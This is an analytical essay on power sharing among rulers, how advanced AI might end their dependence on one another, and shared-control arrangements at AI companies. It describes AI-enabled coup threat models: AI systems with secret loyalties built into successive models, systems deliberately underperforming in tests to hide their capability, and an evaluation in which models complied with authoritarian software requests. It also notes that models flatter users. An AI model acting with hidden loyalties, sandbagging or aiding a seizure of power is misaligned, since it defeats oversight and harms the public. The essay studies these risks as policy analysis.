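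Not all small groups suffer from groupthink, as 't Hart, Stern and Sundelius point out in *Beyond Groupthink*, and many governments have the opposite problem. *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision Making* describes a range from groupthink to "polythink", in which members are too divided to decide well. It cites an account of George W. Bush's administration that found three camps that disagreed about America's role in the world. Argentina's junta had both problems, since its armed services fought over state companies but agreed on the killing.

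### Rulers who fear one another

Most of these experiments used people who barely knew one another, shared the same reward and met for only an hour or two. Members of a ruling group may work together for decades, want different things and risk prison or death if they lose an argument. These differences could change the results in either direction, but fear probably harms a group's decisions the most.

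Colleagues can correct a leader's mistake only if they say what they think. If all five members of a group repeat the strongest member's opinion, their stated judgements have a correlation of 1, and the group is no better than that member alone, however varied their private views. When Mao purged Peng Dehuai in 1959 for criticizing the Great Leap Forward, the party also attacked officials who agreed with Peng. Others then pressed on with the policy, and the famine grew worse. The Princeton students gave up their objections almost immediately when they risked only mild embarrassment, so a formal veto may do little for someone who expects to be shot for using it.

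Venice's nobles made disagreement safer by voting in secret, using cloth balls that fell silently into the ballot boxes. A secret vote lets people reject a bad plan, but it does not give them the confidence to explain its flaws in public.

Rivalry could also improve decisions, because a rival has a reason to look for a leader's mistakes that a student paid to take part in an experiment does not. Khrushchev's colleagues noticed his mistakes, but they presented their full list only when it was safe to remove him, two years too late to affect the decision to put missiles in Cuba.

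Colleagues who have known each other for a long time may learn whose judgement to trust on which subject. But they also come to share assumptions, and they may trust each other too much, as the few men who decided to invade Afghanistan seem to have done.

Evidence from real leaders is scarce because few governments release records of their discussions. The best comes from the United States. In a talk, Kertzer (2022) presented a study with Tyler Jost, Eric Min and Robert Schub of 2,881 foreign policy discussions between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They used machine learning to estimate how hawkish each of 1,073 officials was, meaning how readily he favoured force. The more hawks dominated the discussion, the more likely aggressive policies became, even after allowing for the president's own views.

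American advisers who disagreed with a president risked their jobs rather than their lives, so the study is weak evidence about how frightened colleagues behave. But it does show that advisers can influence even a leader whose decisions they cannot veto. Together with polarization, this influence may help to explain why Weeks found juntas more ready than civilian party leaderships to start military disputes. Officers who already think force works, and who mostly discuss it with other officers, are likely to become surer of it. A diplomat who knew the enemy and could safely disagree would probably improve such a group's judgement more than another general would.

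## Whether AI would end rulers' dependence on one another

Pinochet's fellow commanders could refuse to help him overturn the 1988 plebiscite because sailors, airmen and police officers took orders from them. All rulers depend on subordinates such as soldiers, officials and workers. Rulers who share power also depend on one another, largely because each commands subordinates whom the others need. Most writing about AI and political power deals with dependence on subordinates. For instance, *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) finds that automating work is among the greatest threats to democracy, and that automated armies would add to the danger by giving autocrats more power.

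Machines that can replace soldiers can also make the generals who command those soldiers less valuable, but whether they do depends on whom the machines obey. Lepidus lost his share of the Roman empire when his legions went over to Octavian. Machines that obeyed only Lepidus would have stayed with him and made him much harder to remove. AI could therefore leave a ruling group helpless against one of its members, or protect each member better than human armies have.

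### Forethought's three risk factors

"AI-Enabled Coups", a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need other people. It describes three ways advanced AI could change this.

One way AI could end rulers' dependence on one another is through an AI workforce openly loyal to a single leader. A president could argue that military systems should simply obey the commander-in-chief. In a war scare, the army might deploy them before anyone had decided how they should respond to an illegal order.

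An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the army or the government while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the heads of AI projects are the most likely to arrange this. They could have each generation of AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next, until systems loyal to them reached the armed forces.

The remaining risk factor is that a few executives or officials could have exclusive access to the best AI systems for strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking.

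All three appear in one of the report's invented scenarios. The US government puts its AI development under a single director, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. These systems make the military's new machines secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director has robots surround the White House. He begins as one powerful official among several, so the scenario describes an official becoming more powerful than his colleagues as well as a coup against a democracy.

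Forethought also considers what might happen after a coup. A leader who needed human supporters to win could later replace most of them, including his closest allies, with AI they had helped to build.

Forethought said in its April 2025 report that all three risks required AI far more capable than anything then available. Open or secret loyalties in AI systems would also matter much less if governments and armies did not use AI widely.

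### How one member could gain on the others

The most direct effect of AI would be to make a colleague's following less useful. In June 1957 Khrushchev needed Zhukov because the army would listen to him. If the army had consisted of machines that carried out the First Secretary's orders, neither Khrushchev nor his opponents would have needed Zhukov.

A leader can also make colleagues less necessary without automating anything. Kaire (2026) argues in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* that new sources of wealth let a leader bring in new allies and weaken established elites. In China, one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the new Central Science and Technology Commission, and the state promotes AI firms that share Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. Executives who owe their success to Xi could become an alternative base of support, although Kaire thinks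 it is too early to know how far this will go.

Kaire's research gives a reason to doubt that the public would always suffer if such elites grew weaker. When Mexico opened its economy, its presidents repressed opposition groups they had long tolerated, to compensate party insiders who feared losing influence. A president who did not need those insiders would have had less reason to repress those groups, but fewer people could have stopped him from doing worse.

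AI could also help one member watch the others. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI will never reliably pick out dissidents from a whole population, because real threats are so rare. Suppose a system is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people.

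This argument is much weaker for a ruler's colleagues. If the same system watched 20 of them, four of whom were plotting, and its errors were independent, it would have about an 82 percent chance of identifying all four plotters and accusing nobody else. Real accuracy would surely be lower, since there are few past plots to learn from and experienced politicians know how to talk in private. But a leader can dismiss a colleague on suspicion alone. The plot against Khrushchev in 1964 went on for months partly because the head of the KGB, whose officers should have uncovered it, had joined it. The plotters would have found it harder to subvert an AI system that reported directly to Khrushchev.

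Power could also shift before colleagues noticed. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people would think and negotiate no faster than now. They calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times its historical pace. The men who removed Khrushchev spent months sounding out members of the Central Committee, and a leader whose power doubled in that time might have become too powerful to remove.

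Forethought adds that the people running an AI project could hide how capable its systems had become, for example by having them deliberately do badly in tests. The others might then learn how powerful a colleague had become only after he had passed the point at which, in Svolik's account, they can no longer remove him. Secrecy could therefore matter more than it did in Stalin's rise.

Finally, a coup would need fewer participants. Davidson discusses this in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers generally want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever seems to be winning, and a plotter's main task is to convince them that he has already won. A plotter whose machines obeyed him would have less convincing to do. Davidson thinks a tenth of an automated army could be enough if the rest stayed inactive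 during the crisis.

A plotter with fewer recruits also runs less risk of a leak like the one that doomed Doge Faliero.

But colleagues who wanted to remove the leading member would also need fewer helpers. That could make their threat more credible and keep him within the agreed limits. It could equally make every member more nervous, since none could count on a leak to warn him of a plot and each would have a reason to strike first.

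### How AI could protect power sharing

If each member of a ruling group had equally good AI, none would gain much over the others. Forethought accepts that a small group would struggle to take over a country where everyone had the strongest systems. It also suggests that AI systems from rival developers could monitor one another. The LessWrong forum post *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* similarly proposes AI systems with different allegiances, following James Madison's idea that ambition should counteract ambition.

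But equal access to AI does not guarantee equal power. Davidson points out that people with excellent AI still could not install it in robots that the government controls. Co-rulers would be safer if each commanded separate machines, as Chile's commanders each kept control of their own branch of the military. But Sudan's generals also had separate forces, and they went to war with each other. Human soldiers sometimes end such wars by deserting or refusing to fight, which loyal machines would not do.

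AI could also make promises easier to trust. AI auditors could show a ruler's colleagues whether the ruler was telling the truth, as councils do in Boix and Svolik's theory. The auditors could check far more than a council can, including every payment, appointment and military order. Forethought suggests that AI systems could alert independent parties if anyone asked for help with a coup.

Even if AI gave colleagues better information, they would still have to act on it, and an AI auditor could be secretly loyal to the person it was meant to check. Forethought thinks secret loyalty would be especially hard to rule out if one AI project were far ahead of the rest, because only that project's own systems might be able to inspect its work.

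The most promising possibility is that AI systems could refuse orders from one person acting alone. Torigian argues that the Soviet leadership had no impartial third party to enforce its rules. Military AI systems that required consent from several members of the ruling group before any major operation could fill that role. They might do so better than soldiers, whose loyalties are hard to know in advance. Members could test the systems together before relying on them, whereas Khrushchev's opponents in 1957 learned only during the crisis that the army would not support them.

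Current models are not dependable enough for this. *The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, March 2026) tested five leading models on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. But when asked for routine changes to software that plainly served an authoritarian purpose, all five complied almost every time.

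Newer models may do better, but a ruler taking power gradually would rarely need to announce his purpose. A system meant to restrain him would have to infer it from a series of ordinary tasks. A model's refusal also protects the ruler's colleagues only if the person giving the order cannot remove it. Hall notes that the head of an AI company might be able to change a model at will, and no test of the public version would reveal this.

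Hadshar notes that someone seeking power may hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn on him. On AXRP, the interviewer, Daniel Filan, argued that a company able to give its AI a secret loyalty should worry that the AI had secret goals of its own. Davidson was not convinced, because a company already selling the system widely would presumably have accepted this risk. But he agreed that a plotter would probably have to spread the system faster than a cautious company would, so real worry about its goals could hold the plotter back.

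Davidson also thinks it might be very difficult, especially in secret, to bring all the hundreds of different systems in an automated military under one person's control.

Even a leader with perfectly loyal machines would need chips, electricity and data centres. According to the LessWrong post, running AI on a large scale depends on a few companies, including the chip designer Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. The people who control these supplies could gain some of the influence that generals lost. Those who control electricity would have more immediate influence than those who control chips, because a power cut stops a data centre at once, while installed chips would keep working for years after deliveries ended. Control over supplies would protect a ruling group only if different members controlled different supplies.

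Like Mexico's one-term rule, these protections would be easiest to set up before anyone was clearly ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

### How much rulers still needed people in 2026

Iran is the clearest recent evidence that AI has not replaced armed men. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven cameras to identify women who broke its dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that many women still defied the code, and that millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime survived because its forces and foreign militias used extreme violence, killing perhaps more than 30,000 people, and the cameras could not have saved it if enough of those men had refused to attack protesters.

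The summary of Lian's *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Journal of Democracy, 2026) makes the general point that surveillance does not enforce anything by itself, and that enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) also questions the common assumption that AI mainly benefits autocracies.

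In the United States, AI has made the government depend on a new group, the companies that supply the models. In early 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, opposed the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Hall, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of trying to gain a veto over how the armed forces operate. Hegseth's complaint suggests that an AI supplier can have some of the leverage over a government that a military commander has. That leverage is weaker if the government can get an equally good model from another company.

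AI companies are probably closer than armies to replacing their staff with AI, because models can already do much of the companies' programming and research. Outsiders may find it hard to tell how far this has gone, and the political effects could also be hard to see. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined elections continuing while a few oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

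Several observations would help to show whether rulers were becoming less dependent on their subordinates and on one another:

| Where to look | Dependence is shrinking if | Dependence remains if |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | One person can direct large numbers of armed machines without going through other officers | Commanders who could refuse still control separate forces |
| Government | Ministries keep working through strikes and mass resignations | The leader has to bargain with officials to get policies carried out |
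| AI companies | One executive can alter the strongest model, or use it unmonitored | Several people must approve changes and can see how executives use it |
| Supplies | One member controls the chips, electricity and data centres | Different members control them, or outsiders do |
| Ruling group | The leader removes a powerful colleague and lets machines do the work | The leader has to find a trusted person to take over |

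A purge by itself would be weak evidence that AI had ended a leader's dependence on his colleagues, since Stalin removed his without any AI. Xi's purges have raised doubts about his army's ability to fight, which suggests that he still needs generals even if he does not trust them. If a leader could leave senior military posts empty without weakening the army, his remaining generals would have lost most of their power over him.

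## Whether several people in control of AI would choose better ends than one

If one person or a small group controlled AI so capable that nobody could ever remove them from power, they would no longer need soldiers, officials or voters. What happened to everyone else would then depend mainly on what the rulers wanted. Several rulers might want better things than one would, or they might just have the same faults as a single ruler and also quarrel with each other.

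### The moral-diversity model

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that between 10,000 and 1,000,000 people would have to hold power for the long-run future to go nearly as well as it could, assuming they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do.

Its main model concerns distant galaxies, which advanced AI might bring within reach. "Bodhisattvas", named after Buddhist figures who devote themselves to others, want to fill the universe with flourishing beings. "Rivals" want something incompatible just as strongly, such as endless copies of themselves. "Easygoers", the great majority, want a pleasant life in the Milky Way and care little about the rest. If galaxies were auctioned, easygoers would bid for the nearby ones and leave the distant ones to bodhisattvas and rivals. One bodhisattva could therefore do a lot of good without persuading anyone. The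 model assumes that bodhisattvas have the correct values, meaning those the author would endorse after careful reflection.

If a fraction p of people are bodhisattvas, the chance that a random group of N people includes at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Nobody knows p. Forethought guesses that between 0.1 and 50 percent of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10 to 50 percent of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 percent of the remainder have the right moral intuitions to start from. Multiplying these gives anything from 1 person in 4 to 1 in a million:

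| How common bodhisattvas are | One ruler | Seven rulers | 10,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 25% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 7% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.07% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0007% | 1% |

If 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, seven rulers are seven times as likely as one to include a bodhisattva, but the chance is still negligible. If every tenfold step in Forethought's range of frequencies is equally likely, the average chance of including at least one is about 2 percent for one ruler, 10 percent for seven and 68 percent for 10,000. Nearly all of the increase from one ruler to seven comes from the possibility that more than 1 person in 100 is a bodhisattva. If they are rarer than that, any advantage of a handful of rulers over one would have to come from something else.

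### Shared goods, disagreement and destroyers

A larger group might also pay for things that all its members value a little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines a moral public good as something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each holder values a unit of spending on a shared good at m times a unit spent on a private project, where m is less than 1. Anyone who switches to the shared good alone loses by it. If all N holders switch, each gives up 1 and gets N × m in return, so the deal is worthwhile when

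N ≥ 1/m

A million people who each valued the shared good a thousandth as much as their private projects would all be a thousand times better off, by their own standards, if they switched together from those projects to the shared good. Seven rulers would switch only if they each valued it at least a seventh as much as their private projects. Forethought thinks people could value it as little as a millionth as much, so seven rulers are usually far too few.

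Each holder of power would also prefer to let the others pay for moral causes. Forethought therefore favours a government that can tax everyone, although seven people could probably watch one another more easily than a million could. The argument fails if people spend a fixed share of their wealth on moral causes whatever the price. A group could also agree on a shared goal that was worthless or cruel.

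The most likely benefit of a small group is disagreement. A person who seized power alone might be surrounded by dependants who never argued with him, whereas a colleague with his own power could argue more safely. In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from going from one person in power to somewhere between ten and a hundred. Including a second faction would also help, for instance if government officials and an AI company's staff took power jointly.

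A leader with unusual values could also use AI to develop the best case for them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a similar argument about ordinary societies, made by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen, in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026). They think most unusual moral visions are mistaken, but a few are advances. A small group is unlikely to include someone with one of these advances, so this benefit mostly requires larger numbers.

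Sharing control among more people also makes it more likely that one of them is a "destroyer", someone willing to ruin most of the future or to threaten to. Forethought's wild guess is that between 1 person in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million would do this. On that guess, the chance that a random group includes a destroyer is at most 0.07 percent for a group of seven and up to 63 percent for a group of 10,000. Including destroyers in the model lowers the best number of people to share control to about 10,000. But Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage before the others stopped him.

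All these figures assume a random group, but Forethought points out that people who seize power together are likely to be close-knit and to come from similar backgrounds, such as a single company. Seven old colleagues may disagree about little that matters, which would shrink the gain over one ruler. People who seize power may also be worse than average. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) argues that people willing to take over are more likely to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others.

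### The argument that secure power improves rulers

Seth Herd takes a more hopeful view of a single ruler in his LessWrong essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Past rulers feared overthrow, took what they needed from their subjects and heard mostly what their advisers thought they wanted to hear. Herd argues that a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would escape all three problems. The ruler could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, so even slight goodwill would be enough. Herd also argues that the ruler would probably become a better person over decades or centuries of safety and honest advice.

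Herd estimates a 90 to 99 percent chance of a good or very good outcome under one powerful person. The main danger is that the person is a sadist or a psychopath who would not improve however safe they were, which Herd considers 1 to 10 percent likely. Herd stresses that these estimates are guesses and would prefer that nobody build such AI until people understand it better.

Herd mainly compares one-person rule with a world where many people each have their own powerful AI. Herd expects competition in that world to bring out the worst in people and to reward whoever strikes first. But Herd thinks a small cooperative group sharing one AI system would probably be safer than a single ruler. If no member could gain from a power struggle, roughly averaging the members' wishes would remove most of the risk from one person's horrible values.

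The difference between sharing one system and owning several can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that anyone who gains power has a 5 percent chance of being malevolent, independently of the others:

| Who controls the AI | What would have to go wrong | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | He is malevolent | 5% |
| Seven rulers sharing one system by majority vote | At least four are malevolent | 0.02% |
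| Seven rulers with a system each | At least one is malevolent | 30% |

If the group were friends who had chosen one another, the chance that most of them were malevolent would be closer to the chance that a single ruler was, because one malevolent member would make others more likely. A majority of decent people could also be persuaded or frightened into doing something terrible.

Herd's essay grew out of a written debate with the LessWrong user cousin_it, who expects one or a few all-powerful rulers to treat everyone else badly. Cousin_it points to Leopold II, who was good to the Belgians while his agents brutalized the Congolese, over whom his power was far less limited. People whose labour a ruler does not need may fare even worse, as Native Americans did when settlers wanted only their land. Cousin_it thinks competition among several such rulers would not help, because those who spent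 least on ordinary people would win.

### Fear or character

If past cruelty came mostly from fear and need, a ruler who felt neither should behave better. Van der Maat's finding that leaders often began mass killings while fighting their own colleagues supports this. But Stalin's police carried out their worst killings in 1937 and 1938, when he already dominated the leadership. Herd could answer that Stalin still feared plots and a German attack. That may be true, but no ruler has ever been perfectly safe, so there is no historical case that tests the claim directly.

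Leopold's case is also hard to interpret. Herd attributes the atrocities in the Congo to the profits from rubber, which a ruler with superintelligent AI would not need. One reader of the essay objected that a willingness to hurt people for a modest profit is exactly what bad character means. A ruler with that character might still want revenge, worship or converts, even with no use for rubber.

Psychologists have studied power on a much smaller scale. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 48 papers covering 14,871 people and found that briefly making people feel powerful had no significant overall effect on how much they helped others. *Taming the Lion* (Weick, Vasiljevic and Sedikides, 2018) reviews studies in which powerful people became aggressive only if they were already inclined to do harm or if their position was insecure. In its own survey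 of 100 people, mostly students, feeling powerful had no overall link with aggression. People who felt more powerful were more aggressive than others with the same self-esteem, but they also tended to have higher self-esteem, which seemed to offset the difference.

These results count against the idea that power always corrupts, and they partly support Herd on insecurity. They also suggest that character matters. Research described in *Out of Control!?* suggests that power amplifies people's existing dispositions, and *Cheating at the Top* reports that a dominant personality explains dishonesty more consistently than holding power does. Students who feel influential for an afternoon are a poor model for a permanent ruler. But if power mostly amplifies character, a great deal depends on who gets it, and colleagues who can overrule a bad leader are a valuable safeguard.

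### An honest adviser

Herd's hope that a ruler would grow morally depends on an AI adviser that tells him the truth. Today's models often flatter their users, but Herd expects a superintelligent one to do so only when asked. A ruler would have to ask for flattery himself and would remember asking.

Cousin_it thinks rulers will choose an AI that already agrees with them, and cites the American government's demand that Anthropic's models not restrict what the government does. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, David Althaus argues that fanatics regard doubt itself as evil and that some malevolent people see empathy as weakness, so neither would want an adviser who might change them. Althaus quotes Holden Karnofsky, who expects some people to build AI to promote their religion rather than question it.

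Even perfectly honest advice might not lead everyone to the same values. Herd expects most people eventually to want freedom and well-being for others, while keeping plenty for themselves. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* suggests instead that a superintelligent Confucian and a superintelligent Taoist might each examine the world and decide to stay as they were. A ruler's empathy may also extend only to his own group. A commenter on the online essay *alignment to evil* argues that people can be kind to those they care about and sadistic to everyone else, and that a permanent ruler's circle of concern could shrink as easily as grow.

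How much a ruling group gains from disagreement depends partly on how AI advises its members. If AI already gave a leader the best arguments against his plans, his colleagues would add little by repeating them. If it flattered him, they might be the only people left who could contradict him. But each of them might have a flattering AI too, and Forethought warns that the benefit of disagreement disappears if the members retreat into separate circles of friends and AI systems. The experiments on groups and war suggest that discussion would not help much with a prejudice they all shared.

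### Bargains and threats

People with different values can make a moral trade, exchanging concessions so that each thinks the world has improved. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025, written partly with Fin Moorhouse) gives the example of a majority who want a comfortable utopia and a minority who want as much happiness as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took the other galaxies, both would get nearly everything they wanted. Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups competing for power may expect to gain more from a compromise than from a winner-take-all fight.

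Trade works less well when people want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two believers who each want everyone in the universe to worship a different god have little to offer each other. Trade also helps outsiders only if somebody with power cares about them. Rome's triumvirs, for example, made bargains at the expense of the people they listed for execution.

Rulers could also extort their colleagues by threatening what they care about. If one ruler cares about animals and another does not, the second can threaten to torture animals unless the first hands over resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate what happens if rulers spend 1 percent of all resources on carrying out such threats. The future loses only 2 percent of its possible value if harms and benefits count equally, but it is worse than nothing if a harm counts a hundred times as much as a benefit. Better people may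 also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who do.

One-person rule avoids the danger that equals will threaten each other. When several people rule, AI might reduce that danger. *freeing thucydides*, a speculative essay on whether AI could end struggles between great powers, suggests that rivals unsure of winning would use AI to negotiate and enforce a settlement. A comment on the essay objects that higher stakes could instead make the risk of losing intolerable and lead the rivals to fight.

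If several rulers shared a single AI system and could use it only by agreement, they would find it harder to carry out threats against one another, since each threat would need the others' consent. Each could still refuse to cooperate until he or she got something in return, as Anaya apparently did over the Falklands.

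## Arrangements for shared control of advanced AI

Shared control of AI means that no one can direct a powerful AI system's most consequential uses alone. No leading AI company appears to have published an arrangement of this kind. Some do divide the power to choose directors, who can dismiss a chief executive but do not operate the models.

### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two bodies with more power than ordinary shareholders. The Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders, holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects and removes most of the directors.

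Any four of the seven founders can decide how the founders' share votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Seven people voting yes or no always produce a majority, so this rule matters only if someone abstains, a seat is empty or there are more than two options. It still gives the founders a reason to compromise, because a deadlock would hand the decision to outsiders. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven own only about a tenth of the company.

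The special share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three members for 90 days. That could take a very long time, because the founders can name confidential, ranked successors (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*), who count towards the minimum of three, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprinted Reuters report. The same report says that a founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed "for cause". Keeping the successors' names secret may reduce the danger that one of them tries to take over early, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing who might one day control the company.

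The trust elects four of the seven directors but has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). In practice, it has not always had a board majority. In early October 2026 it had filled only three of its four seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Its directors therefore had half the votes on a board of six, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties.

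The trust may also be less independent than it looks. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the founders helped choose the first trustees, and quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders hold special shares that carry votes on only a few matters.

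Frazier also found no explicit rule in the filing requiring that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. Therefore, although it is fairly clear how many people it takes to win a shareholder vote at Anthropic, the number it would take to misuse Claude is much less clear.

### OpenAI in 2017 and 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2017 its founders agreed that it needed a commercial arm to pay for computing power but could not agree on who would control it. Elon Musk wrote that he would have initial control but that this would change quickly as the board grew. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman replied that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work). They also asked Sam Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him. The talks collapsed, and Musk left the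 board in February 2018.

Musk's promise may have been sincere, but it resembles the one Chile's commanders made when they talked of taking turns as president. Sutskever and Brockman could refuse easily because nobody was in control yet. If they had accepted and waited to see whether he kept his word, they would have needed his consent to change the terms.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, by then chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of its six members supported the decision, including Sutskever. According to Fortune (2026), nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Sutskever changed sides within three days. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Fortune says safety concerns reportedly contributed to the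 dismissal, but an independent review that Stokel-Walker cites attributed it to a breakdown in trust instead.

The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, but like Khrushchev's opponents in 1957, they had a majority on their own body and lost to people outside it. OpenAI was worth little without its staff, and the staff wanted Altman back. Many of them also had money at stake, since they would soon be able to sell some of their shares. If AI systems had already been doing most of the research, a threat to resign would have mattered less. The board might then have prevailed, or Altman might have been able to ignore both the board and the staff, depending on who controlled the systems.

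OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. Stokel-Walker reports that a non-profit foundation now owns 26 percent of the commercial company and can appoint or remove all its directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. However, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so they would often be overruling their own decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote.

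Altman or his designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee can stop a release. This is a real check, but an executive who wanted to use a model to gain power might use it inside the company without ever releasing it, and the committee's power over releases would then be of little help.

### Companies with one controlling owner

The stock-market listing of SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands, according to Ya Libnan. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so he could vote out the directors if they dismissed him. At Anthropic, the trust's directors could dismiss Dario Amodei, and he could not replace them by himself.

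In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle complaints about children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had raised the issue for years. An owner without a majority of the votes might have had to listen earlier. But investors have often done well under founders they cannot outvote. Since 1980, technology companies that gave some shares extra votes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with one class of share trailed by 2.4 points, according to data that Lichtenberg cites. These figures include companies with one controlling founder and companies with several, and they measure returns to shareholders, which may be a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe.

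### How many people must agree

Suppose five people control one AI system and, as in the example of seven rulers, each independently has a 5 percent chance of wanting to do something catastrophic with it. If the system acts whenever at least k of them agree, the chance of a catastrophe is

P(k) = sum, for j from k to 5, of C(5, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(5 − j)

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of five. The same formula shows how often the group would fail to do something necessary, such as shutting down a malfunctioning system. Suppose each person would see the need for it 80 percent of the time:

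| Who must agree | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance that a necessary action fails |
|---|---|---|
| A single ruler | 5% | 20% |
| Any one of five | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 26% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 67% |

Five people who can each act alone are more than four times as dangerous as a single ruler. If three of the five must agree, the group is about 43 times safer than a single ruler and also misses fewer necessary actions.

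Requiring four votes instead of three removes most of the small remaining risk of catastrophe, but the group then fails to act about a quarter of the time when it should. If the two kinds of decision come up equally often, the change is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is at least 180 times as bad as a missed necessary action. That might well be true for some uses of AI, but a group that needed unanimity for everything could become deadlocked, like Argentina's commanders, who could not agree to sell a state company.

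These figures depend heavily on independence. Suppose that one time in five the whole group thinks as one, so that either everyone wants the catastrophe or nobody does. The chance that at least three want it is then

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.12% ≈ 1.1%

This is about nine times the original figure, even though no member has become more dangerous. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together, some of them have known each other for more than a decade, and two are siblings, so their judgements are probably far from independent.

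A dominant member raises the risk even more. If one of the five has a colleague who always votes with him, the chance of a catastrophe under the three-vote rule rises to about 0.7 percent. With two such colleagues, he controls three votes and the chance returns to 5 percent, the same as under a single ruler. A chief executive who sets his colleagues' pay and can end their careers might acquire two followers without anyone changing the rules.

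### Proposals for spreading control

Forethought recommends giving several independent institutions access to the most capable AI systems, so that no company or ministry has sole access. If five institutions each had a separate system, any one could act alone, as under the worst rule in the table, but an attempt to seize power can fail if the other four resist it. On the same 5 percent assumption, separate systems would be safer than a single ruler if the others could stop about four attempts in five. That seems possible for a coup but much less likely for an engineered disease, which could spread before anyone knew who had released it. The case for separate systems is therefore strongest if each institution receives help with strategy, auditing and defence, but not with designing weapons.

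A joint international project would instead put one system under several governments. Intelsat, which 11 countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is a useful precedent. Its American member began with 61 percent of the votes, but important decisions required at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, so the United States could block almost anything but could not decide important matters alone. It also had influence beyond its votes, because the American member managed the satellites and American rockets launched them. A joint AI project would have the same problem if all its data centres were in one country, since the host government could seize them.

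Countries that expect to lose votes may refuse to join. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, in which no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union expected the Americans and their allies to outvote it, and rejected the plan. A veto might have been necessary to get the Soviet Union to join, but it would also have made enforcement harder.

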